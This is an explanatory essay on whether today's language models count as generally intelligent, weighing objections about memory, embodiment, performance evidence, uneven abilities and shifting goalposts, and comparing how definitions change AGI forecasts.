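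The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, complained that users cannot tell a model something and expect it to remember. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because of this weakness. Chen and his colleagues mention "instant learning" as an unfair demand, since people don't learn instantly either. Karpathy is asking for much less. He wants a model to remember what it is told, as a new employee who hears on Monday where the files are should still know on Thursday.

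Poor memory is a stronger objection to the claim that AI can do people's work than to the claim that it is intelligent. Brain surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form most new long-term memories, yet he later scored above average on an intelligence test. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, although he could not have held most jobs without help.

### Bodies

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticises the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She thinks much of human understanding may depend on having a body. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and has long argued that text teaches them too little about the physical world.

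Chen and his colleagues reply with the example of Stephen Hawking, who for years communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without becoming any less intelligent. The example shows that intelligence doesn't require movement. It is less convincing against Mitchell, because Hawking had grown up with a healthy body and kept whatever he had learned through it about space and objects.

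Even if people need a body to learn these things, a machine might learn them without one, and researchers can test whether it has. The Remote Labor Index gives LeCun some support, since AI systems did better at pictures than at usable 3D models. But some models now learn from images and video as well as text, so his objection depends on how much that training can teach them.

### Whether performance is enough

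The fourth premise, that what a system can do is the right evidence, has attracted the most philosophical criticism. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) raises the problem of a look-up table. A machine could pass any conversational test by looking up its answers in an enormous list with a sensible reply to every possible conversation, but few people would call such a machine intelligent.

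Nobody could build such a list, because even a fairly short conversation can go in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that performs as well must be doing something cleverer. But the worry still partly applies, because models can memorise parts of a test, and some of their success then comes from looking things up.

*Nature* also published replies, including *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), whose title states its objection. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour without inferring intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that this mechanism alone could not explain a system's behaviour.

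This standard seems too strict. Engineers could explain any machine's behaviour by its mechanism if they understood that mechanism well enough, so only a poorly understood machine could pass. Language models are also less well understood than Vannacci suggests. Engineers know how a model produces one word after another, but Bergen says they lack a detailed account of how its abilities emerged.

Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* makes a better point, that a convincing conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence now than it would have been in 1950, when Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation. Nobody had yet trained a program on billions of human sentences to sound like a person, which developers now do deliberately. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual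 humans, and it would be odd to conclude that the model was more human than the real people. The criticism has less force against the mathematical results, because a proof that only sounds right will fail when somebody checks it.

Chollet objects that enough training data can produce skill without intelligence. *Defining Intelligence*, which Gignac co-wrote, similarly predicts that current training methods will produce "artificial achievement or expertise" rather than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their common factor represents intelligence or this kind of achievement. Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 has weakened the objection. A critic who maintains it would have to argue that learning small games is too narrow a test, or that Astra relied too heavily on its maker's memory features.

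### The uneven ability profile

Karpathy has called the mixture of brilliance and incompetence in AI models "jagged intelligence". Chen and his colleagues answer that nobody is good at everything. They point out that nobody considers people unintelligent for being unable to control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

But the fifth premise relies heavily on problems with clear instructions and definite answers, which models handle well. The evidence is weakest for "competent practical reasoning", since models still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its employees. Most people would also fail these tests outside their own profession. Still, most adults can take on some ordinary job and keep doing it for months as circumstances change, and neither test shows that a model can.

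The argument therefore shows that existing models have general intelligence in a modest sense, meaning that they are competent at a wide range of mental tasks and excellent at some. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the *Nature* article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many people take AGI to mean a system that could replace a person at most kinds of work, and the article's evidence falls well short of showing that existing models can do so.

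### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts. When a machine beats a grandmaster, passes a version of Turing's test or wins a gold medal, the critics say that this was never the real test. The accusation is sometimes fair, especially when a critic objects to a test only after a machine has passed it.

It can also be right to change the test. Many people once expected that a program able to beat the world chess champion would have to be intelligent in other ways too. Deep Blue showed that this was wrong, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. Critics who change the test should explain what the old one missed.

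People who say AGI is already here can also be accused of moving the goalposts. A podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), described Agüera y Arcas's claim as "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which introduced Morris and colleagues' scale, describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Competence in many domains is a lower standard. GPT-4, one of the models available when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, later scored 27 out of 100 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

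Chen and his colleagues can argue that others raised the standard first, since companies began to ask for perfect reliability or large profits, which people don't expect of an intelligent person. Both sides have a point, because there was never one agreed standard. The fairest approach is to write down the test before anybody knows the result.

### How the definition changes the forecast

Forecasting websites have to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by specific tests, or nobody could tell whose forecast was right. Metaculus has two questions about AGI. For "weakly general AI", one system must pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous sentences, do well on an American school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The stricter question replaces most of these with a longer Turing test, expert-level questions, programming problems and a robot that can assemble a complicated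 model car.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus, July 2026** | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| **Metaculus, July 2026** | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| **AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers** | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| **Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026** | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

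Different people made these forecasts, so the definitions don't account for the whole gap of over twenty years. The two Metaculus dates are a fairer comparison because both come from similar numbers of forecasters on the same website. Requiring a robot and harder tests adds about four years to the forecast.

The wording of a question can greatly change researchers' forecasts. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2023, researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the median answer was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a gap of almost seventy years is hard to justify. Some of these dates evidently depend on what the question makes respondents think of, as well as on what they believe about AI.

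Even a question fixed in advance can become outdated. The mathematics exam in Metaculus's easier question counts only if the system was trained on fewer than ten such exams, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. The question could therefore stay open long after models excel at the exam.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance must reach 50% later than that. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
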